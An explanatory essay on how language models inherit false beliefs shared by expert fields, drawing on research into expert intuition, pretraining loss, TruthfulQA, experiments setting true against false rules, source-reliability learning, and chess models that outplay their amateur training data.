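# How language models inherit the mistaken consensus of expert fields

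## How a field's mistakes get into a language model

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on a large collection of human writing, including textbooks, journal articles, news, forum posts and computer code. Most of the information a model can give about medicine or economics therefore comes from what doctors and economists wrote, and members of those professions have sometimes shared the same mistakes. A *consensus error* is a false or unsupported claim that most of a field's experts accepted, or most of its texts stated, at some time. How a model comes to repeat one depends partly on the field, including why nobody there caught the mistake, and partly on how developers train the model.

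### Decisive feedback

Chess players and programmers get *decisive feedback*, a result that settles quickly and publicly whether a belief was right. A chess player who misjudges a position usually loses within hours, and anyone can look up the result. A programmer who misunderstands a command sees the program crash.

Nutrition researchers get little clear feedback on whether they are right. If a diet prevents heart attacks, the effect appears after decades, in people who also differ in income, exercise and smoking. A psychotherapist whose client recovers can't easily tell whether the therapy caused the recovery, since some clients recover anyway. In foreign policy, nobody can see how a crisis would have gone without the treaty.

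The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had expected to disagree about expert intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing where it fails, and Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuition was very good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that real skill requires two conditions: surroundings regular enough to contain valid cues, and long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Larrick and Feiler, in the handbook chapter *Expertise in Decision Making*, also say that expertise requires immediate and accurate feedback, and add that experience can provide it only where the task is predictable.

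Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that sorted occupations by how well their experienced members perform. Livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and mathematicians did well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts did poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists, and Kahneman and Klein think such mixed results are normal. An auditor may be expert with accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting fraud. So it is safer to assess feedback for each claim than for a whole profession. A therapist learns within a minute that a remark has upset a client, but Kahneman and Klein call feedback on the long-term judgments of therapists and intelligence analysts "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous".

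Feedback can also be quick but misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue and did not wash his hands between patients, so his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease.

### Doctrine, hindsight and confident commentary

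In clinical psychology, a whole profession relied on a belief that the evidence did not support. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with forecasts from simple statistical formulas. The formulas used only part of the information that the clinicians had, yet they were more accurate in almost every study. Clinicians continued to trust their own judgment of patients, and Meehl later gave this as a reason he was reluctant to attend case conferences. A 2000 review of 136 such comparisons found that the formulas were more accurate in 63 and the clinicians in 8, with no difference in the other 65.

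Statistical evidence did not always reduce experts' confidence in their judgment. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the officer school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as confident about each candidate.

Hindsight produces a different kind of error. Kahneman and Klein describe business books that celebrate leaders who made a bold decision on gut feeling and turned out to be right. They write that many of these successes owe more to luck than to genius. Admiring books are rarely written about executives who had equally strong feelings but whose companies went bankrupt, so readers see a connection between intuition and success that the full record might not show.

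Some expert commentary is rarely checked for accuracy. Philip Tetlock checked it in a study of long-term political and economic forecasts, published in 2005. After fifteen years it was clear that his highly educated experts, who did have an audience, forecast political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein explain how such confidence arises and spreads. People feel sure when their information is consistent, whatever its quality, then state their judgment too assertively, and others believe it more than they should. A body of text can be consistent in the same way, as when ten articles agree because they all repeat one weak source.

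### What pretraining rewards

*Pretraining* is the first stage of building a language model. Developers split the text collection into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the beginning of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the token the author wrote, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise that token's probability. It repeats this step an enormous number of times.

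The penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) expresses the quantity that training reduces as the average of −log p̂(x), where x is a passage drawn from the training text and p̂(x) is the model's probability for it. This average is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

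Suppose that 70% of the passages on some question assert a claim and 30% deny it, and that the model has no other information. If it gives the claim probability q, its average penalty is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). This penalty doesn't depend on whether the claim is true, and it is lowest at q = 0.7, where it is about 0.61 using natural logarithms. A model that gave the claim 99% would have a penalty of about 1.39. If the claim were false, and a model somehow detected this and gave it only 1%, its penalty would be about 3.23.

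The model reports 70% because its score is the logarithm of the probability it placed on the right answer. If the score were the probability itself, a model that put everything on the majority view would average 0.7, while one that split its forecast 70/30 would average only 0.58, so training would push every forecast to certainty. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, explains the choice of logarithms this way.

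Kalai and colleagues compare a well-pretrained model to a weather forecaster whose stated chances of rain match how often it rains. They reason that if the model's high probabilities were too high as a group, shrinking them all by a common factor would lower the training loss, so training would not yet have reached a minimum. But a language model is trained to predict what people wrote, so it can predict a field's literature very well and still inherit every doctrine in it.

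The main theorem in the same paper instead shows that models trained on text without errors will still invent facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of birthdays in the text appear exactly once, one should expect wrong answers on at least 20% of birthdays. A model that matched the error-free text exactly would avoid these errors, but matching mistaken text exactly reproduces its mistakes. Kalai and colleagues discuss the case of mistaken text briefly, under the heading "Garbage in, Garbage out", and regard it as too obvious to need a proof.

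*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) describes a small experiment in which models had little besides their training text to indicate which answers were correct. The models were trained on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an error that followed a consistent false rule. They gave the correct solution between 43.5% and 48.8% of the probability, and closer to half when the two solutions were equally long.

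*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports that false statements cluster in real text. In its sample of news articles, about 2% of the events that annotators could label with certainty were false, and two events from one article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that tracks how reliable a document seems can therefore predict the rest of it better. The labels record whether an event happened according to the article, so they only loosely measure an author's mistakes. With a consensus error, signs of reliability may lead the model to predict the false claim, because the careful, well-edited documents are the ones that assert it.

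The 70% in the example is a share of passages, not a count of experts or a measure of the evidence. When a large trial overturns a doctrine, the new result may begin as one paper among thousands of older pages that nobody takes down. The model's answers also depend on a setting called *temperature*, which controls how strongly it favors its most probable output. Near zero, the model always gives the most probable answer, so a 70% majority in the text can become the answer every time.

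### After pretraining

Most people use models that have been trained further after pretraining. In *preference fine-tuning*, developers train a model to produce the kind of answers that human or AI raters preferred, often using a second model that learns to predict the ratings. Kalai and colleagues note that such methods reduce some errors copied from text, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories of the kind that the TruthfulQA benchmark tests. Raters can recognize those errors, but a rater who learned the same mistaken textbook doctrine as everyone else has no reason to mark down an answer that repeats it.

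A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the stated end date of its training text. In *retrieval*, software searches for documents and gives them to the model with the question, which can bring in later findings. A model answers *closed-book* when it relies only on what it learned in training.

### Does reality correct the model?

An argument from AI safety makes these details more important. The argument is about goals and discusses beliefs mainly as a contrast. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky writes that when a system has a wrong belief, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions", and training then corrects the belief. Training does not correct a wrong goal this way as long as the system's behavior looks good on the cases developers test. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares calls good thinking an "attractor well" because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to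 reason accurately, so systems tend toward them. He sees no similarly strong pull toward human objectives.

The argument is plainest in the later supplement. Two capable minds with the same information will come to expect the same things, because there is one reality to predict and essentially one good way to score predictions. They can still pursue different goals, as two equally skilled generals can fight on opposite sides.

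The claim about goals is disputed. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities do. The claim about beliefs matters more for expert fields. If it holds without exception, mistaken doctrines are a temporary nuisance, and more capable models will lose them without special effort.

What a model learns depends on what training checks its predictions against. The supplement gives the example of a model that predicts the next image from a webcam pointed at the sky. Any model that gets good at this will expect blue or grey and never plaid, because the images show the real sky. Pretraining checks a language model's predictions against the next word, which a person chose. A true belief about cholesterol therefore lowers the penalty only so far as it helps predict what people write about cholesterol. The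 supplement suggests that more computing power and data may automatically fix a remaining prediction mistake. But a consensus error need not be a prediction mistake, because a model that expects a textbook to state the mistaken doctrine has predicted correctly when the textbook states it.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), makes a similar point much more forcefully. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (2025), he said that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and that they have no ground truth to check themselves against. Patel objected that predicting so much text requires building a model of the world, and that imitation is a reasonable starting point for later training. He pointed to models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics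 is different because one can compute the consequences of assumptions, whereas facts about the physical world have to be learned from experience. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect the next generation of AI agents to learn mostly from their own experience.

Patel's objection has force, because the text includes trial results, failed replications and the complaints of dissenters as well as doctrine, and a capable model might infer from these together that the textbook is wrong. Soares's argument also concerns future systems that act in the world, and those could run experiments. But how quickly they could learn from experiments depends on the subject. An agent can play a million games of chess in the time it takes to recruit patients for a dietary trial. Where results are that slow, the model may be corrected by human text rather than by reality, and then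 errors in the text matter for longer than Soares's argument suggests.

### Three questions to ask of each case

A model that predicts writers well may have to represent two things, what is so and what a given kind of writer believes. It could then contain the correction to a doctrine and still produce the doctrine. "Does the model know better?" is for this reason too coarse a question, and it helps to split it into three:

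- Can the model state the newer view when someone asks about it directly?
- Does it offer that view unprompted, when the user asks an ordinary question on the subject?
- Does it use the view in applied advice, when the user wants a decision and never mentions the controversy?

The finding about clinicians and formulas is an example. If a user asks what research has found about the two methods, a model trained on Meehl's work can answer. If a user asks how a clinic should judge which patients are likely to drop out of treatment, the model may or may not mention a formula. If a user pastes in a candidate's test scores and glowing interview notes and asks whether to hire the candidate, the model is using the newer view only if that view changes how much weight the interview gets.

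A model's answers to the three kinds of question can differ because of the text it was pretrained on. A question that names the dispute resembles the critical literature, where the correction often follows. A request for a hiring decision resembles ordinary office correspondence, most of it written by people who had never heard of Meehl. A model would therefore tend to score best on a test made up only of direct questions, but many people who rely on it ask for decisions like the hiring one.

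## Training experiments that set true and false claims against each other

When a model's training text contains two incompatible claims, the model may favor the one that is more frequent, easier to predict, or from better sources. In ordinary text, the same claim often has all three advantages, because careful sources tend to agree. Researchers have used specially written questions and small artificial text collections to separate their effects.

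### TruthfulQA and popular myths

A language model may answer falsely because it learned too little from its training text. For example, GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2020, gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123, when the correct answer is 152,643. A model may also repeat a false claim because it learned the text well. GPT-3 answered that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis, which many people believe. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) called this kind of error an *imitative falsehood*, a false answer that a model gives because its training text makes that answer likely. They expected larger models to make fewer arithmetic mistakes but repeat more myths, since larger models predict their training text better.

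To test this, they wrote 817 short questions that some people would answer falsely, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. They tried a first batch on the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and dropped the questions it consistently answered correctly. That left 437 questions, and they wrote the other 380 without testing them on the model. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" passes. A separate score records whether the answer is informative.

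The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions. A person with internet access was truthful on 94% of a sample of 250. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied only "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

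The way Lin and colleagues chose questions could have produced part of this result. If researchers keep the questions that one model fails, that model will look bad whatever the cause of its mistakes. But they found the same decline in GPT-Neo/J, a model family they had not used to choose questions. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. Imitation is therefore a good explanation for many of the false answers, although none of these checks counted how often the myths occur in the training text.

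The decline with size did not last. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025), the benchmark's creators reported that the best model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to the human level. Scores also seemed to rise with size among base models, which have had only pretraining. Base models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, so the creators attribute a substantial part of the improvement to training after pretraining. A model can therefore get better at predicting human text without repeating more myths. A larger model may also be better at recognizing when a question calls for the kind of answer a reference work would give.

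High multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA may overstate how well models tell true from false, because the answer options contain clues. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the older multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators then released a version with two options per question. Models' scores on the two versions were closely related, which suggests that models had not been exploiting the flaw much. The new version also contains clues. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as length and the number of negations. It correctly labeled 68.9% of answers as true or false, again without the questions. This comes partly from the subject matter, since the true answer to a question about a myth is often "no".

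Written answers avoid clues in the options, but they need grading. *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 70.13% of the questions truthfully, as judged by another language model.

For studying consensus errors, a bigger limitation is how the benchmark defines truth. Lin and colleagues used a standard similar to that of scientific articles or Wikipedia, so a model can score well by giving the experts' view instead of the public's. If the experts were wrong, the benchmark could count their mistake as correct.

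### One correct and one incorrect solution

Krestnikov's experiment removes differences in popularity and prestige between correct and incorrect solutions. He trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. The two solutions looked alike and came from no named source.

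The incorrect solutions were of two types. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x correctly simplifies to 2x + 15. In one collection, the incorrect solution contained a random slip and might end in 2x + 11. In another, the incorrect solutions applied the same false rule to every problem of a given type. If the rule is that a(b + c) equals ab + c, the answer becomes 2x + 5.

To measure which solution a model favored, Krestnikov listed every incorrect solution that his program could have generated for a problem and calculated the correct solution's share of the probability:

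share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ))

The sum covers every incorrect solution on the list. The training text contained the correct solution once, one incorrect solution once, and the others never. A model that only copied these frequencies would split its probability evenly between the two solutions it had seen, so the correct solution's share would be 50% however long the list was. A share clearly above 50% therefore means that the model favors the correct solution more than frequency alone would explain.

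Most earlier work compared the correct answer with a single incorrect one, which can make a model look better than it is. Suppose a model has learned that half the solutions are wrong but can't predict which of ten possible errors will appear. It gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each error 5%. The correct solution is then ten times as likely as any single error, even though the ten errors together are just as likely as the correct solution. The pairwise score in the table is the percentage of problems on which the model gave the correct solution a higher probability than the one error in the training text.

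| Parameters | Random errors: correct share | Random errors: pairwise score | One false rule: correct share | One false rule, equal lengths: correct share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

With random errors, the largest of these models assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct solution. A model of the same size trained on a second, differently built collection assigned it 59.4%. This preference is real but modest, and the pairwise score overstates its distance from 50% about fourfold. The smaller models' low shares are hard to interpret, because small models also assign probability to errors that never appeared in their training data. In a related collection with no errors, the correct solution's share was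 only 64.1% at 3.5 million parameters, but 99.7% at 86 million.

With one false rule, no preference for the truth appeared at any size. The shares are slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and a model tends to give shorter strings more probability. The last column covers only problems whose true and false solutions were equally long. Krestnikov also found no preference when he altered Wikipedia paragraphs by a fixed scheme that, for example, always replaced France with Japan.

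The type of error also affected what the models wrote. Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models solve test problems by always choosing the most probable next token. Models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of the problems, while those trained with the false rule solved 35.5%. This method can produce a correct answer that has less than half the probability, as long as the rest is spread across different errors.

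### The compression explanation

Krestnikov originally explained the difference by compression. A model can store a correct rule once and use it on every problem, but it must store random errors one by one. A single false rule takes about as much space to store as the correct one. On this account, a model should favor the truth more strongly when the false system takes more information to describe.

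He tested this by increasing the number of false rules and choosing one at random for each problem. Going from one false rule to two barely changed the correct solution's share of the probability, which went from 47.9% to 47.8%. The pairwise score rose from 47.0% to 79.1%, which looked like strong support, but it rose only because the model divided the same probability between two false answers.

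Another test used a single false rule, which added a number from a fixed table to a product. A longer table gave the model more to store. In the 86-million-parameter models, the correct solution's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% as the table grew from 1 number to 64, when Krestnikov counted only the incorrect solution in the training text. When he included all the possible incorrect solutions, the share fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. He withdrew the claim that preference for the truth grows with the length of the false system's description, and now treats compression as the idea that motivated the work.

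He can't explain one exception in the test. With a table of one number, the rule was a single consistent falsehood, but the correct solution still held 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. This rule changed only the first multiplication in a problem and left the later steps correct. A consistent falsehood can therefore lose to the correct solution, and nobody yet knows which features of a rule decide this.

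In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, Krestnikov compared random errors with errors that followed a learnable pattern, in which the last digit of a number in the problem determined which of ten wrong amounts the false solution added. The correct solution's share was between 54.5% and 56.8% with random errors, and between 43.1% and 44.7% with the learnable pattern. In the 474-million-parameter model, however, its share was still 65.1% against the particular error that the pattern selected, so the lower share may mean only that the model was less sure of the arithmetic. The models may instead have come to prefer the false system, and the data he saved aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

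Frequency had a large effect when true and false solutions were unequal in number. The smallest model preferred the false rule in 72% of pairs when that rule produced 60% of the solutions, and in 90% of pairs when it produced 80%. Each problem had only one false answer, so these pairwise figures don't have the usual flaw. Random errors were less damaging. With four random errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 36.1% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from copying frequencies. Independent errors don't reinforce one another, which is part of how a model can outperform the people it learned from.

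### From toy mathematics to a scientific doctrine

A scientific doctrine is more like the false rule than the random errors. Students learn one version of it and apply it to many cases, so a model can predict what the next textbook will say. Krestnikov's results show that training a model to predict text does not, by itself, reliably lead it to favor the truth over such a rule. They can't show how strongly a large model would favor any particular doctrine, because his models were tiny by commercial standards and were trained on almost nothing else.

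A large model's training text may contain facts that conflict with a doctrine. Krestnikov tested a simple version of this by adding cross-checks to problems with a false rule, so that the results of different calculations had to agree. The smallest model then scored the correct solution higher in 70.9% of pairs, compared with 47.2% without the checks. For the largest model, the figures were 60.5% and 51.4%. He measured only pairwise scores here, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If it is real, a model should more easily reject a medical doctrine that conflicts with published trial results than one that nobody has tested. But many doctrines survive because nobody has run the decisive trial, so the training text contains no conflicting result.

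The experiment also used errors that differed from one another, while the truth stayed consistent. In a real dispute, the correct explanation may be one of several competing with a single popular error. Suppose half the texts on a disease state the textbook explanation, and the other half divide equally among five rival explanations, one of which is correct. A model that copied these frequencies would give the textbook explanation 50% and the correct rival 10%. At a temperature near zero, it would state the textbook explanation every time, even though half the authors had rejected it. Krestnikov did not test this arrangement, but the result follows from the same arithmetic that makes scattered errors weak.

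### How a model learns which sources to trust

Like human readers, models give some texts more weight than others. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting life histories, with different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, subjects of study and employers. They wrote each person's two histories in different styles, with five texts per history. They then fine-tuned (further trained) LLaMA-2-7B, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, on these texts and checked to which version of each fact the model assigned a higher probability.

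The newspaper version beat the novel version on 63.9% of the facts and the social media version on 60.7%. Scientific reports did about as well against novels and social media, and tied with newspapers. Correctly spelled texts beat badly spelled ones 59.5% of the time. The preference varied a lot between facts, with newspapers beating novels on 80.1% of birth dates but only 55.0% of employers. The newspaper version still won when the test sentences read like a novel, so matching styles doesn't fully explain the preference.

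In the Pythia family of models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size. The model with 6.9 billion parameters favored the newspaper version 77.3% of the time. Larger models may therefore be less likely to learn errors from careless posts, but more likely to learn them from well-edited articles.

Li and colleagues suspected that models favor a style because texts in that style usually agree with the rest of the training text. To test this, they attributed conflicting histories of the same people to two groups of invented newspapers, then added unattributed texts about some of those people. The model had no preference when the added texts supported both groups equally, but when most of them supported one group, it favored that group's claims even about people the added texts didn't cover. The model could learn this preference even when the only difference between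 two sources was whether an issue's volume number was above or below 1,000.

The preference for newspapers over novels disappeared when the additional texts agreed with both equally often, and it reversed when nine out of ten agreed with the novels. In this experiment, the model's preference for formal writing depended on how often other texts agreed with it. These results come from fine-tuning on invented biographies, so they don't prove that pretraining creates the original preference in the same way.

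*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result with GPT-3. The researchers invented 60 chatbots and had two fictional sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, describe each one differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included unsourced descriptions that matched one of the two sources' descriptions. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20, for which it had seen only the conflicting reports.

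The model gave TechNews's version for 98% of the remaining chatbots when TechNews had matched the unattributed descriptions every time, and for 92% when it had matched them 75% of the time. A model that always gives its most probable answer would behave like this, since it should follow the more reliable source every time, even if that source is sometimes wrong. The test covered only recall. Berglund and colleagues also tried to have the model act on the more reliable source's description, but their early attempts were inconclusive.

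### When the error is in the textbooks

In both experiments, a source counted as reliable if it agreed with other training text. Agreement is a sensible guide when most texts are right, and it helps a model reject many popular myths, but it helps much less when textbooks share a mistake. Textbooks agree with one another on thousands of correct claims, which is a good reason to treat them as reliable, so a model will tend to accept the claim they all get wrong too.

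Formality doesn't reliably distinguish a correction from the mistake either, because both usually appear in formal writing. A trial that overturns a treatment may appear in the same journal that once recommended it, with the same careful spelling. The journal's reliability then supports both claims, and the older one has more copies in the training data. Favoring formal writing could even make a model less accurate if patients on a forum were the first to notice the mistake.

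In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) studied a related problem, in which a model has to choose between a retrieved document and its own memory. They showed that which one is right can't be determined from the size of the disagreement. Resolving the disagreement takes separate evidence about each source and an estimate of how often the documents are right. That overall estimate is least useful for a consensus error, where a normally reliable source is wrong.

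Experts can also resolve such conflicts by judging the evidence behind each claim. A cardiologist may trust one large randomized trial over a hundred earlier articles that repeat a colleague's opinion. Ordinary pretraining has no rule for weighing evidence this way, and in medicine, reviews written before a change in guidance can outnumber the newer ones for years.

Developers could try to give better evidence more weight by repeating some documents during training or by labeling documents with their source. The position of a label seems to matter. Li and colleagues found that the model's internal representations grouped together sources with similar records when the source's name came at the start of each biography, but not when it came at the end. This makes sense because the model processes text from left to right, so it has already predicted the text by the time it reaches a label at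 the end.

The choice of label also matters. Giving extra weight to textbooks and leading journals should reduce popular myths, but it would also strengthen any mistake those publications share. Labels for date and study type would at least distinguish a 1985 review from the large trial that later contradicted it. The model would still have to learn to give the trial more weight, which would be harder if it estimates reliability from agreement among sources and the trial contradicts most of the earlier literature.

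## Chess and mathematics, where models passed the people they learned from

Mistakes that vary from person to person harm a model less than a mistake everyone shares. If the mistakes vary enough, the model can become more accurate than any of the people who wrote its training text. Chess is a good place to test this because ratings measure each player's skill. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three models on records of amateur games, and two of them played better than every player they had learned from.

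### Learning chess from weak players

The games came from Lichess, a free chess website that raises players' ratings when they win and lowers them when they lose. From about a billion games, the researchers made three training collections, one each for players rated below 1000, 1300 and 1500. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in a written record of moves. The training text contained no pictures of the board, rules or player ratings.

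Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of difficulty. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability, the models trained on players rated below 1000 and below 1300 reached ratings of roughly 1450 to 1500. Under the usual rating formula, someone rated 1450 should score about 93% against someone rated 1000. At a temperature of 1, where a model plays each move as often as it predicts people would, the models did not surpass the players they were trained on.

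The comparison with human players is indirect. Zhang and colleagues estimated Stockfish's rating by playing it against programs that imitate Lichess players of known strength, with a margin of error of about 45 to 59 points. The improvements were several times larger than this margin, so calibration error is unlikely to explain them.

The third model, trained on players below 1500, did not get past 1500.

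### Why the most popular move can beat every player

Suppose that k experts each choose moves with certain probabilities, and that every expert is equally likely to have supplied any given example. A perfectly trained model then predicts the average of their probabilities:

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x)

Here x is the position, y is a move, and fᵢ(y|x) is the chance that expert i plays it. Under these assumptions, a model at temperature 1 chooses moves at the averaged probabilities, so its expected score is the average of the experts' scores and can't exceed the best expert's.

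Lowering the temperature changes this because it makes the model favor the move with the most support across players. Suppose one player finds the right move 40% of the time and otherwise loses a knight, while another finds it 40% of the time and otherwise loses a rook. Their average gives the right move 40% and each blunder 30%, so a model that always takes the most probable move is right every time. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low enough temperature beats the best expert exactly when the most popular choice does, but not that the most popular choice is right.

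In the model trained on players rated below 1000, low temperature seems mostly to have removed blunders. The researchers used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after the model's moves at a temperature near zero, and after moves it might have made in the same positions at temperature 1. The average chance was only slightly higher at the low temperature, about 40% compared with 37.8%, but in some positions it was more than 5 percentage points higher. The model also played Stockfish's first choice 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. This is still fairly weak chess. The researchers point out that removing errors gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

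Language models usually apply a temperature T by raising each probability p to the power 1/T and then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. (Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula in their proofs, which gives the same result when T is near zero.) Suppose 60% of experts give the right answer, and the rest divide equally among ten wrong answers, at 4% each. At T = 0.5 the model squares each probability before rescaling, and the right answer's probability becomes 0.36 / (0.36 + 10 × 0.0016), or about 96%. The same arithmetic can make a model worse when the experts' most common answer is wrong.

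Now suppose 60% of experts share one false belief and 40% give the right answer. At T = 0.5 the right answer's probability is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36), or about 31%.

| Temperature | Right answer, when 60% are right and mistakes are scattered | Right answer, when 60% share one false belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 95.7% | 30.8% |
| 0.25 | more than 99.9% | 16.5% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0% |

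The two columns move in opposite directions mainly because one mistake is more popular than the right answer in the second group of experts. That group is also less accurate than the first, but low accuracy alone wouldn't make the right answer lose at a temperature near zero. If only 20% of experts were right and the other 80% split evenly among ten mistakes, the right answer would still win by 20% to 8%.

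### Independent votes

In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published what is now called the jury theorem. It applies to a yes-or-no question on which people vote independently and each has the same chance of being right. If that chance is above one half, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the number of voters grows. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority of a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and the majority of a group of 101 about 98%. When each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority of a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

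The voters' independence matters as much as their accuracy. If 100 of the 101 voters copy the remaining one, the jury is unanimous but still right only 60% of the time. Similarly, fifty textbook chapters that rely on the same review article are closer to one vote than to fifty.

Chess players are more independent than that. Two beginners who have never met can lose a queen in quite different ways. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model trained on players below 1500 failed because those players' moves were less varied. They suggest that a player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random slips, while a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player who makes them. In a sample of a million games, they checked positions with more than 100 recorded moves and found that the variety of moves fell as the rating limit rose.

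This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. Stronger players might choose similar moves because they share a mistake or because they have all found the good move, and the measure of variety can't distinguish between these. The comparison also covered only three rating limits.

### Experts who know different things

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model might outperform its sources. One is voting, which is termed *skill denoising*. In *skill selection*, the model learns different subjects from the people who know them best. In *skill generalization*, it combines facts from several people to answer a question that none of them could.

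To study all three, they invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places and simulated experts who each knew part of it. Each expert wrote paragraphs that mixed true facts with false ones, and the researchers fine-tuned existing language models on the result. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and made different mistakes, a small model (GPT-2) answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

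Skill selection doesn't need a vote, but it does require people to write more about the things they get right. For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues give a necessary condition:

E[(r(a,x) − r(b,x)) × (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

In this formula, r(a,x) is how well expert a does on question x, g(a|x) is the share of the text on that question that a wrote, and E is the average over all questions. Suppose a lawyer is right on 90% of legal questions and 30% of medical ones, while a doctor has the reverse record, so each is right 60% of the time overall. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field and 20% in the other's, a model that copies the text at temperature 1 is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of the time. The model beats both people because most of the text in each field comes from the person who knows it better.

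The condition fails when the expert consensus is wrong. Suppose doctors are right about one disputed treatment 10% of the time and outsiders 50%, and doctors still write 80% of the text. The model is then right 18% of the time, whereas a model trained only on the outsiders' text would be right 50% of the time.

In the experiment on selection, each simulated expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but models came close to perfect accuracy when there were enough experts and the experts wrote mostly about what they knew. Abreu and colleagues present this as an answer to misconceptions that many non-experts share. But they appear to have made the false facts by random substitution in this experiment too, so it doesn't directly test a popular misconception, and it is even further from testing a mistake that the specialists themselves share.

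Skill generalization was harder. One expert might know where a composer was born, and another might know which river runs through that town. To name the river in the composer's birthplace, the model has to combine the two facts. A model with 1 billion parameters answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on which words tend to occur together. Varying the wording of the training text raised the model's score to 37%, and letting it write out the intermediate step raised the score above 60%.

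This route could in principle lead a model to a correction that nobody had written down. If some papers show that a drug lowers a blood marker, and others show that lowering the marker doesn't prevent deaths, a model could combine the two findings and infer that the drug may not prevent deaths. The experiment can't show how often that would happen, because its experts wrote only true facts in this part.

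### Predicting authors and knowing more than they do

In *GPTs are Predictors not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argues that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. He is responding to people who think a model trained on human text can't become smarter than the people who wrote it. A person can make a table of large numbers and their prime factors by starting with two primes and multiplying them, but a model that reads the product first would have to factor it to predict the rest of the line. Similarly, scientists write a results section after seeing the results, but a model has to predict them from the preceding text.

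This seems right as an account of what training rewards. A model that could factor the numbers would get a lower penalty than one that guessed, so the training objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability. Several people who replied to the post questioned how much of that improvement a real model achieves. One gave the example of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a program can win a third of its games without learning anything about codes.

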